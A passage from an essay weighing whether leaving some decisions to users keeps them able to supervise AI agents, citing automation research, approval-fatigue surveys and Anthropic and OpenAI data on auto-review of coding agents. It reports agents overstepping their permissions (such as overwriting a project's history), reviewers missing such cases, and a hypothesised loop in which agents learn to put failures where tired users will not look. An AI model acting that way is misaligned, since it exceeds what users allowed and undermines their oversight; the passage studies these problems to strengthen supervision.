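A more accurate model would probably not have prevented the maths students' poor exam results. Bastani and colleagues compared problems that GPT-4 usually got right with those it usually got wrong, and its errors did not seem to be the main reason for the results. They concluded that students were using it as a crutch. A model that is always right is even easier to rely on. Liu and colleagues' assistant already had the correct solutions, and people still did worse afterwards. *Exploring the effect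 of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, also found no significant difference in learning between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4, though both models are now old.

None of these trials used an agent that carries out a whole task. Shen and Tamkin expect such agents to do more harm, because users of a chat assistant have to work out what to ask. Some of their participants spent several minutes composing a single question. This is a prediction, and users might also learn more from better models. But an agent that returns a finished itinerary gives the parent very little to think about.

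### Answers and decisions

In most of these experiments, people were spared the work of solving a problem that has a right answer. Few experiments involved choosing among acceptable options, as an agent does when it picks a restaurant. A parent who lets an agent pick one of three good restaurants avoids much less work than a maths student who asks for the answer to a fractions problem, and these results don't suggest that the parent will become worse at anything as a result.

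Fan distinguishes who has the authority to decide from who does the thinking, though reserved decisions tend to combine the two. A student whose teacher sets every exercise does all the thinking without any authority over what to work on, while a parent who takes the top hotel on an agent's ranked list has the authority but does almost no thinking. In the studies of skill, the thinking seems to have mattered rather than the authority, although no one has yet randomised it directly. Researchers can assign people a tool that gives hints, but they can't make them use the hints.

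Doing a task mechanically doesn't seem to build skill. Some programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study retyped the assistant's code by hand, and they took longer than those who pasted it but learned no more.

The supervision argument therefore supports leaving a decision to the user only if it requires the kind of thinking the user will need later. Choosing from three hotels may give the parent some agency, but it is poor practice for judging a mountain drive. Planning a day's route from a map is better practice, because she has to estimate times and notice where things could go wrong.

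It also means that an agent could protect the parent's skill without leaving her any decisions. It could ask how long she thinks the drive will take, show her its own estimate and then choose the route itself. If that works as well as reserving the decision for her, it would count against premise 5 of the supervision argument, which requires that no less burdensome method works as well. The agency argument is unaffected, because it depends on her choice being valuable whether or not she learns from it.

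Choosing may involve skills such as knowing what one likes, thinking of options nobody has listed and recognising when to stop looking. These studies hardly measured them. The closest evidence comes from the pilots who struggled to decide on the next navigation step, but a flight has far fewer acceptable next steps than a holiday. To find out whether delegation weakens these skills, researchers would have to give two groups of users the same options, let the agent choose for one group, and test both groups months later on choices they make alone. Fan proposes linking people's records of AI use to later unaided tests while varying whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or evaluation. We would learn much more about skill from that, but not what happens when people stop choosing.

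### Which skills are worth keeping

People who expect users to adapt can accept most of this evidence but deny that it matters. Workers have let skills go before, as in Shen and Tamkin's example of accountants who moved on to finding better bookkeeping and tax strategies once software took over routine calculation. Practising an obsolete skill takes time that people could spend on a useful one. In nearly all the experiments, researchers tested people after taking the AI away, but someone whose agent is always on her phone may rarely have to work without it. On this view, the losses reported in the studies are the early part of a shift to different skills.

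Most of the studies can't rule out that users who delegate gain a new skill in place of the old one, because they tested only the old skill. Shen and Tamkin partly accept this idea. They left code-writing questions out of their quiz and expect that remembering the exact form of a command will matter less than designing a whole system.

The argument is weaker for skills that people need to judge the AI's work. Adaptation is supposed to leave people the job of supervising. Supervisors of AI-written code have to find errors, and this is where the programmers with AI help did worst. Having AI available also doesn't always make up for poor judgment. Tsipursky describes a study of 758 knowledge workers in which those with AI were 19% less likely to solve a problem that researchers chose because it was beyond the AI's abilities.

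Fan doubts that history is a reliable guide here. Earlier technologies took over simpler mental work, and schools responded by teaching the harder work that machines couldn't do. But students now hand over the harder work as well. In an Anthropic analysis of 574,740 student conversations, the most common tasks were creating something (39.8%) and analysing something (30.2%). Teaching harder work may therefore not be as effective a response as it used to be. The analysis doesn't show that the students learned less, since the conversations contain no test results.

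Liu and colleagues add that a skill can matter even if a machine can perform it perfectly, because other skills depend on it. A child who never learns fractions will struggle with algebra. But AI can do algebra too, so this reason applies only if these skills eventually lead to something people still need or want to do themselves.

On the family trip, the parent could safely forget how to compare cancellation terms or fill in a booking form. Forgetting how to estimate how long a mountain drive will take would be riskier, because she may have to check the agent's proposal or find her way without a phone signal. She might also want to keep some skills for pleasure, as some people who own calculators still do mental arithmetic puzzles.

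An agent that serves the whole family has more reason to leave route planning to her son than to her, at least until he can do it himself. She learned to plan routes before she had an agent, and if she lets the skill lapse she can probably recover much of it with some practice. He hasn't learned to plan routes yet, and the evidence that AI help can stop people learning is stronger than the evidence that it makes experts forget.

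## Whether making some decisions keeps people fit to supervise

Premise 2 of the supervision argument is that a parent needs knowledge of the situation as well as skill to supervise the agent. She may read maps as well as ever, but if the agent has run the first four days of the holiday, she may not know how far the family has driven that day or whether the hotel beyond a mountain pass will hold their rooms. She may then be a poor judge of whether to drive over the pass that evening. Premise 3 implies that she loses this knowledge if the agent decides everything, and premise 4 implies that making some small decisions would preserve both her knowledge and her skill. Psychologists have tested versions of these premises, mostly on people supervising simulated aircraft and industrial plants.

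### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gave the classic argument that automation can make people unfit for the work it leaves them. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants.

1. Designers see human operators as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can.
2. Operators are left with what the designers could not automate, plus the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
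3. Taking over requires skill and knowledge, which fade without use.
4. It also requires knowing the current state of the plant, which takes time to learn.
5. Machines tend to fail in unusual conditions, so operators need more skill than usual just when they have less.
6. People cannot watch attentively for rare failures for long.

On the third step, Bainbridge argued that operators acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. She warned that the first automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack that experience. On the fourth, she noted that manual operators sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

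For the sixth step, Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Plants made operators keep a log of the readings, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A parent can likewise approve an itinerary without noticing what is in it.

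Bainbridge drew on other people's research and did not test the whole argument herself. Parts of it fit the parent badly. The parent does not have to keep watching a dial, because she can read the itinerary later. Unlike a pilot, she can often deal with a problem by staying where she is. The fourth step fits her well, because if the coast road closes at dusk, she has little time to learn four days' worth of arrangements.

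One of Bainbridge's remedies was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or to have them practice on a simulator if that wasn't possible. Reserving some decisions for users applies the same idea to AI agents. She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She thought operators valued their skill partly because it let them know they could take over if necessary.

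*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviews three fields that depend heavily on technology and concludes that the ironies remain, although technology has become faster and more reliable.

### Knowing what is going on

Psychologists call knowledge of the situation *situation awareness*, and usually divide it into perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. On the fourth evening, the parent perceives that the coast road is closed. She understands what the closure means if she knows that the next hotel gives away unclaimed rooms at nine. She projects what will happen next if she works out that the family would reach the top of the pass in the dark.

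People who have been watching a system instead of running it tend to notice failures later and handle them worse. Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*. Endsley, an engineer who did much of the early work on situation awareness, attributes it to loss of skill and loss of awareness. Awareness suffers because people stop paying attention, get different feedback from the system and take in information passively.

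In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine. The crew did not realise how serious the problem was until the aircraft was falling towards the Pacific, and they recovered it only just above the water. An agent could hide trouble similarly. If it has moved two bookings because of the weather, the parent may still think the week is going smoothly when the storm arrives.

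Endsley and Kiris tested the idea in 1995 with a navigation task in which people had help from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the system failed. They thought the most likely cause was people's shift from working out the answer to receiving it.

Short periods of automation may do no harm. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues, 1991), 24 non-pilots used a flight simulator in which one of three tasks switched between manual and automatic control every ten minutes. The participants performed no worse after an automated period than before it. This is consistent with premise 3, which concerns an agent that decides everything, but suggests that a parent who hands over one afternoon has little to fear.

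### Ten minutes of doing the task by hand

The closest test of premise 4 is *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996). Participants used a flight simulator for three 30-minute sessions. They kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The system sometimes missed an engine malfunction, which participants were supposed to catch.

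In the middle of the second session, one group did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. A control group left the task automated throughout. All three groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes by hand, the first two groups caught significantly more than the control group, even though the engine task was automatic again.

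*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of papers from a US Navy research programme, gives detection rates for an experiment of the same design with 18 non-pilots. They caught about 35% of failures in the first 40 minutes. In the ten minutes after the manual period, the groups that could be given the task to do by hand caught about 60%, against roughly 30% for the control group. In an earlier experiment, people caught over 75% of malfunctions when they did the engine task by hand but only about 32% when it was automated, so the manual period seems to have restored much of the ability to detect failures that was lost through automation.

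The effect also appeared in experienced pilots, who caught more failures to begin with. It faded over the following blocks, but detection improved again in another group that took over the task a second time, half an hour after the first. This suggests that the parent would need to make decisions regularly, because one at the start of the holiday would do little to help her supervise by the fourth day.

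Two more experiments in Morrison's collection concern how often to hand a task back and who should decide. In one, performance fell as control switched more often between person and machine, though it fell less when the person controlled the switching. In the other, the benefit of handing the task back looked about the same whether people had to take it or could refuse, but the analysis was unfinished. If that result holds, an agent would not have to force decisions on users to keep them alert.

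A later experiment tested whether handing control back to people helps them deal with an emergency. Lyu, Li and Lee (2023), in *The Effects of Adaptive Automation on Pilots' Flight Control Performance*, put 26 student pilots in a Cessna simulator and shut down the engine after 42 minutes. Each student made two flights. On one, the autopilot flew until the engine failed. On the other, the student flew by hand for two minutes at minute 10 and again at minute 30. The table shows how well they kept the aircraft level after the failure; lower numbers are better.

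| Measure | Autopilot throughout | Two manual periods | Difference statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pitch (nose up or down) | 6.86 | 5.79 | No |
| Average roll (tilt to one side) | 9.21 | 6.37 | Yes |
| Fluctuation in pitch | 115.34 | 58.79 | Yes |
| Fluctuation in roll | 251.14 | 126.83 | Yes |

The students also looked at the instrument showing the aircraft's attitude more than twice as often while cruising, even when the autopilot was flying. So the manual periods seem to have changed what they paid attention to. But the three significant results were only modestly significant, and students who were new to the simulator may just have benefited from four extra minutes of practice at what the researchers measured.

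### Results that count against the proposal

In these experiments, people took over a whole task. When an agent leaves a decision to the user, though, she usually only makes the choice, while the agent finds the options and carries out the one she picks. The main experiment that separated these parts of a task gives little support to the idea that choosing alone keeps people fit to supervise.

Kaber and Endsley had 30 students play a computer game in which coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen and the players had to eliminate them in time. The game had ten levels of automation, which differed in whether the person, the computer or both did each of four tasks: watching the screen, generating strategies, selecting one and carrying it out. Now and then the automation failed and the students had to play by hand for a minute. In other trials the researchers froze the game and asked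 the students what was going on.

Students recovered from failures faster if they had been carrying out actions themselves, one at a time, than if they had queued them in advance, perhaps because those who queued actions were thinking about future moves. But students understood the state of the game better when they did not have to select the strategy alone. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) likewise reports lower workload and higher situation awareness when the computer did the selecting.

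If holidays worked like this game, the agent should select the hotel and the parent should book it, which is almost the reverse of reserving the decision for her. This division probably worked better in the game because the game was fast. Kaber and Endsley suggest that selecting a strategy took time the students needed for watching the boxes. A parent who chooses a route at breakfast also has time to look around. The result applies better to the fourth evening, when being asked to choose a restaurant could distract her from the weather.

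Making a choice also doesn't ensure that people check the information behind it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. One aid diagnosed faults and left the rest to the student, another also recommended what to do, and a third carried out the repair once the student confirmed it. Only students who had used the third aid had more trouble returning to manual control. But students failed to check the diagnoses properly whichever aid they had, so planning the response themselves did not make them more careful. The parent could likewise choose between two routes without questioning the agent's claim that both are open.

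The students' experience of the aid's errors mattered more. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that seeing the aid fail affected people more than seeing it work. In earlier studies using a similar task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and those who had never seen the aid fail in training were less likely to check it. A user who has caught her agent in a few mistakes may therefore supervise it better than one who has made many small decisions herself, such as where to eat.

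Automation can also improve situation awareness when people have too much to do. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009), participants supervised air and ground vehicles on a simulated reconnaissance mission while answering messages and watching a map. They noticed more changes on the map and understood the mission better when a computer identified targets for them. They noticed even more changes when the computer was set to help only after they had been missing some. Similarly, a parent travelling with two small children may know more about her holiday if the agent makes some of the decisions for her.

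### From an engine gauge to a bank transfer

The engine experiment had people practise the same task they later had to monitor. An agent that leaves low-stakes decisions to the user would have them practise one kind of decision and supervise another. Suppose the agent proposes to pay a $2,400 deposit on a holiday house by bank transfer, because the owner has written that card payments are not working. To judge this, the parent has to recognise a common pattern of fraud and know that bank transfers are hard to reverse. Choosing restaurants would not teach her either of these things.

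Practice at doing a task can make people better at watching a machine do it. In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982), 18 people either controlled a moving display or watched it run automatically, and had to notice when its behaviour changed. Those who had controlled it first were better at noticing changes when they later only watched. Practice at watching did not help people who later took control, perhaps because people with manual experience seemed to rely on different cues. The experiment used the same system for both tasks, so it did not test whether the skill transfers to a different one.

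Training can fail to transfer even between similar tasks. In a master's thesis on training people to watch for rare signals, Szalma (1997) found that feedback changed how people responded in tasks that required comparing things, but not in an otherwise similar task that required an absolute judgment. Hilburn notes that evidence for the benefits of adaptive automation comes mostly from control and monitoring tasks. None of these experiments tested everyday choices.

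The engine experiment counts against the idea that making any decision, even one that builds no transferable skill, would keep the parent involved enough to read the itinerary and notice the odd payment. Participants flew the aircraft and managed its fuel by hand the whole time, yet they missed about two-thirds of the failures in the one task they had handed over. The related tasks did not keep them alert to the automated one, and may have made their monitoring worse by taking up their attention.

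A small decision would prepare the parent for a large one only if it drew on some of the same knowledge or made her notice the same warning signs. The studies of skill suggest that she would also have to do the relevant thinking herself. If Bainbridge is right about how operators learn, the parent would also have to find out how her decision turned out. She would also need to have made it recently enough to remember what she learned.

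The table applies these conditions to four small decisions. The last column is a judgment, since nobody has tested any of these pairs.

| Small decision | What the parent practises or learns | Proposal she might have to judge | Likely help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of four restaurants | What her family likes, local prices | The $2,400 bank transfer | Almost none |
| Decides how to pay a small deposit, after checking who is asking for it | How to check a payee, which payments she can reverse | The $2,400 bank transfer | Some |
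| Plans a day's drive from a map | Driving times, the kinds of road in the area | The evening drive over the pass | A good deal, if she did it recently |
| Puts the week's outings in order | Where the family will be, which bookings she can move | A new itinerary after the storm | A good deal this week, little on the next trip |

Ordering the outings takes no special skill, but it gives the parent an up-to-date picture of the week. Premise 4 is more plausible for this kind of knowledge than for skill, because she can learn where the family will be on Thursday from a single decision, though she could also learn it by reading a summary. The experiments on passive processing give some reason to think she would remember it better if she planned the week herself, but they did not compare planning with reading a good summary.

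### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervising an agent requires critical thinking, knowledge of the work and awareness of what the agent is doing, and they say long use of AI weakens all three. Users also have to check the agent's steps while pursuing their own goals. They often do this by answering a stream of requests, which leads to approval fatigue. The paper concludes that current ways of building and using agents harm oversight, and that developers should give overseers' needs as much weight as agents' abilities.

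The slogan is stronger than the evidence for it. Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on studies of people who used AI to do their work, and the studies of skill had mixed results. In the flight experiments, people who had handed over a task monitored it poorly when they were busy with others, and they improved after doing it themselves for a while. So people who hand a task over completely may well get worse at overseeing it, but those who regularly do part of it might not. Mitchell and colleagues seem to agree, since they recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI.

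Their most original argument is that poor oversight could change the agents themselves. Developers often train models on people's reactions, and judge deployed agents partly by how often users approve or reject what they do. If tired users quickly approve plans that come with fluent explanations, and the developer counts those approvals as successes, training will favour agents that produce confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. Users then have less reason to look closely, and their approvals become less informative.

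This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval is the target and approval differs from careful agreement. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent able to predict what a user will not inspect could put its failures there. They call the loop "potential" and report no case in which anyone has observed all of it. There is evidence for parts of it. For example, Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them.

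Leaving some decisions to users might weaken the loop slightly. When the parent plans a route before seeing the agent's version, the developer learns what the parent wanted without the agent's influence. If she picks from a ranked list, her choice may just reflect the ranking.

Mitchell and colleagues consider three objections. The first is that the effects on people's thinking are modest and will shrink as users adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that she has to follow as they happen. They also cite users' reports of losing focus and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI. Finally, they argue that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up.

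The contrast with search engines is good, though it applies less to an agent that presents a finished plan and waits. The other evidence is weaker, because people who write about losing focus may not be typical, and brain connectivity during essay writing reveals little about whether someone would catch an agent's mistake. The objection is therefore still open, particularly for people who supervise agents only occasionally.

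Another objection is that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they reply that users need to think critically to make use of an explanation, that explanations can be wrong or create unwarranted trust, and that no interface can fix the tiredness caused by long sessions. Bainbridge suspected in 1983 that operators may learn less about the plant if a display presents information so well that they don't have to think about it.

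The last objection is that human oversight will become obsolete once developers succeed in *alignment*, making AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated, that safety frameworks and laws already require oversight, and that systems flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will inevitably make mistakes. They add that training AI on people's preferences will not help if those people are too tired or too trusting to notice problems. The point about laws shows only that people have to supervise, not that their supervision does any good.

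### Whether users will need to supervise at all

That objection is a direct challenge to premise 1, which holds that people will have to supervise agents on some consequential matters. The premise could fail if agents became so reliable that checking them did more harm than good. A user who checks proposals will sometimes stop a bad one, but will also sometimes reject a good one. Leaving aside the time it takes, the average benefit of checking a proposal is

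*p* × *d* × *H* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L*,

where *p* is the chance that the proposal is bad, *d* is the chance that she catches it if so, and *H* is the harm she then prevents. The second part is the cost of false alarms: *f* is the chance that she rejects a good proposal, and *L* is what that costs her.

Suppose a bad mountain drive would do $50,000 worth of harm, and refusing a good one costs the parent $200 for a hotel room. She wrongly refuses 5% of good proposals and catches 60% of bad ones. If one proposal in a thousand is bad, checking saves her an average of about $20 per proposal. If one in ten thousand is bad, checking loses her about $7. She breaks even when roughly one in 3,000 is bad, or roughly one in 1,500 if she catches only 30% of bad proposals, as the control group did with engine failures.

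These figures are invented, but they show how reliability and fitness to supervise interact. Supervision becomes less valuable as agents become more reliable, but it stays worthwhile for longer when the supervisor is fitter or the stakes are larger. So premise 1 will probably fail first for small matters and last for dangerous ones. Everyday agents are not close to that point in general, since the best of them failed more than a third of the time on ShellBench.

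The parent may also learn little about the proposal in front of her from the agent's average record. An agent could do excellent work on ordinary trips and still handle a storm or a fraudster badly. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, so testing before release will miss some failures. As agents become more reliable, users will see fewer failures and probably become worse at catching them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

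The opposite challenge is that agents will become too capable for users to judge. Bainbridge saw this problem too. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person, using more information and more precise criteria, the person cannot check that each decision is right, only judge whether it seems acceptable. If designers installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why they should trust that judgment to overrule it. Bainbridge called supervising such a computer "an impossible task". A computer could decide more slowly, using methods that people can follow, but then it might decide less well.

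This is a serious problem for premise 2, because skill may not be enough. If the agent has combined weather forecasts, traffic records and the car's tyre data to predict that the pass is safe, the parent won't improve on that prediction by practising with a map. She could still know things the agent doesn't, such as that her mother is terrified of mountain roads. She also has the authority to decide how much risk her family should take. Making some decisions herself could help her keep track of her family's circumstances and wishes long after her driving estimates have stopped being useful. The supervision argument would then be narrower, and it would be narrower still if the agent remembered everything the family told it.

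Some people will have to supervise AI whether or not they are good at it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit assessment. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. An amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

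These rules would not normally cover an agent that plans holidays. For the people they do cover, there is less of a problem with whether practice carries over to supervision. A loan officer who oversees an AI system could decide some applications herself before seeing its answer. She would then be practising the task she supervises, like the participants who took over the engine gauges. But applicants have a lot at stake, so to practise safely she might have to use old applications whose outcomes the bank already knows. That would be closer to Bainbridge's simulator than to reserving real decisions for her.

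## What agents ask of users now, and the limits of attention

Premise 5 of the supervision argument holds only if the benefits of reserved decisions outweigh the burden, and much of that burden is the attention they take. While the parent plans a day's drive from a map, she isn't reading the agent's approval requests, and agents already make many of them. The best data on how people handle these requests come from programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale.

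### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them in Claude Code, its programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can turn on full auto-approve, which lets it act without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 used it in over 40%. Some of the experienced users may have wanted the setting all along and taken a while to change it.

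Users can also interrupt the agent while it works, and experienced users did so more often. People with around ten sessions behind them interrupted in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn is everything the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.)

Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. A newcomer checks each action beforehand, so she rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong, acting more as a consultant than an approver. Users' reasons for interrupting give this some support. When Claude classified 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context.

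But more interruptions don't necessarily mean better supervision. Users who have turned off the prompts can't refuse an action by answering "no", so they have to interrupt. Some of the rise may be objections they would once have made at a prompt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. In 17% of interruptions the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14% the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step herself. The users who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the product enough to keep using it.

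Counting interruptions per turn may also exaggerate the change. In a later study, Anthropic found that an instruction from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert to about twelve. If new and experienced users differ by as much, new users, who interrupt 5% of turns, would interrupt once per 100 actions, and experienced users, who interrupt 9%, would do so slightly less often, once per 133. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarized the February figures as showing that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

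To choose between these readings, researchers would need to know how many of the agent's serious mistakes each group caught. The number of interventions is a poor substitute. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have supervised less closely or had less to correct.

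People also seem to be less involved in complicated work. In data from other companies' agents built on Anthropic's models, Claude judged that a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes impractical as tasks involve more steps. It advises governments not to require approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that advice, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports it.

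### Why the agent stops

Claude Code also stops on its own, and it asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. The table lists the common reasons in a sample of 500,000 turns. The last column compares these reasons with the kinds of question an agent might ask. That comparison is a judgment and not part of the study.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
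| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | A choice, which may or may not be a reserved decision |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Missing information |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Missing information about what the user wants |
| To get credentials or access | 12% | Something the agent cannot do alone |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Approval |

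The agent offered a choice about three times as often as it asked for approval, though these figures probably leave out routine mid-turn permission prompts. Claude Code would probably have made most of these choices itself if it had known what the user wanted, so the 35% figure likely overstates how many decisions it deliberately left to users. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that it asks because it is uncertain. Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

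The figure is still useful for judging whether reserving decisions for users is practical. Programmers who use agents already choose between approaches as a normal part of the work, so an agent that offered its user three driving routes would be adding more interruptions of a familiar kind.

### Who makes the decisions in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model identified the meaningful decisions in each session and classified each one as made by the user or by Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, which covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. They made about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

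This resembles the division that defenders of reserved decisions want, but it mostly came about without agents deliberately leaving decisions to users. A user who asks for a program that checks invoices has made a planning decision just by asking. The other 30% of planning decisions are more relevant, because Claude made them and could perhaps have left some to the user.

The line between planning and execution is also harder to draw for a holiday. Where the family eats is a detail of execution for most of the trip, but it may be the point of the evening on the grandmother's birthday. An agent that left planning to users and handled execution itself would still have to work out whether each dinner counted as planning or execution.

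The same study compared sessions by the user's apparent expertise in the task, rated on a five-point scale. A session counts as a *verified success* if the model classified the user's aim as achieved and found firm evidence of this, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
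| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after the session ran into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

Anthropic compared sessions from the same month with the same kind of work, subject and estimated value, and with users in similar occupations, so experts choosing easier jobs probably doesn't fully explain the gap. Most of the improvement was between novice and intermediate users. If that also holds for other work, a parent may need only a working grasp of routes and driving times to direct an agent well.

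These results support premise 2 of the supervision argument, that supervising well takes skill. They do not show that premise 4 is true. Expert users get better results, and users make most of the planning decisions, but the study did not follow people to see whether making decisions had made them more expert. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a program must enforce probably learned them over years of accounting, before she used Claude Code.

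The ratings are also partly circular. Claude judged expertise and success from the same transcript, and it judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A user may therefore look more expert than she is when a session goes smoothly. And the experts let the agent do more after each instruction, which gives little reason to think that they got good results by keeping the work for themselves.

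### Approval fatigue

When people have to approve too many actions, they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

The 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users are tired, because an alert user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were reasonable. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, can't get tired, yet it approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. But a high approval rate does mean that users are reading many requests they have no reason to refuse, and attention tends to slip under those conditions.

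Better evidence comes from what people say they do. *Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission. Among those who answered, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee reported worrying "quite a bit" about the requests at first, but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar ones.

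Time pressure made this worse. One practitioner said they had three hours to deliver a piece of work and read none of what the agent produced. Another said that checking every request would defeat the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Still, 76.6% of people said they look more closely when an agent wants to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected.

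The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and the researchers think the real share who have become less careful is probably higher. An experiment by Yan, which *Let the Agent Do It?* summarises, measured what people did. The 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond what the agent should have done. The participants explicitly approved most of these overreaching actions.

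Approval fatigue also makes approvals hard to interpret. If the parent accepts the agent's first nine restaurants without comment, the agent may infer that she no longer wants to choose restaurants, when she may only have been tired or busy with the children. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that developers not treat repeated approval as a stable preference. If developers train agents on such approvals, the error could spread to every user, as Mitchell and colleagues fear.

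### Asking a second model instead

Developers have responded by having another AI model answer most of the prompts. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in the current project without a check. A second model reviews anything that could do more damage. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. If the second model refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

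In Anthropic's tests, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably worse for someone who carefully checks every action, and says it should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

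OpenAI's automatic reviewer removes even more prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. Most took place in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer where they could do little harm. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under the old system. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so only three actions reached a person.

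Trębacz and colleagues also report that frustrated users tend to turn the restrictions off altogether. An extra prompt can therefore reduce supervision, either because the user pays less attention to each of the others or because she turns them all off. The same could happen with reserved decisions. A parent who finds the agent's questions about dinner tiresome may tell it to stop asking about anything.

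Cutting interruptions from 720 to three frees a person's attention for other things, but it also leaves her with less contact with what the agent is doing. She probably learned little from the 720 requests if she was clicking through them. Still, experiments on automation suggest that people are bad at monitoring the kind of agent that almost never asks them anything.

### How far the programmers' habits apply

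Both of Anthropic's usage studies cover only the company's own products, and the findings on experience, decisions and expertise come from Claude Code, which people use overwhelmingly for software. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the conversations, so they used Claude to classify them. In checks on the data from other companies' agents, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the figures of 87% and 67% are upper limits. The June study also left out sessions that ran without a user present, where supervision may be weakest.

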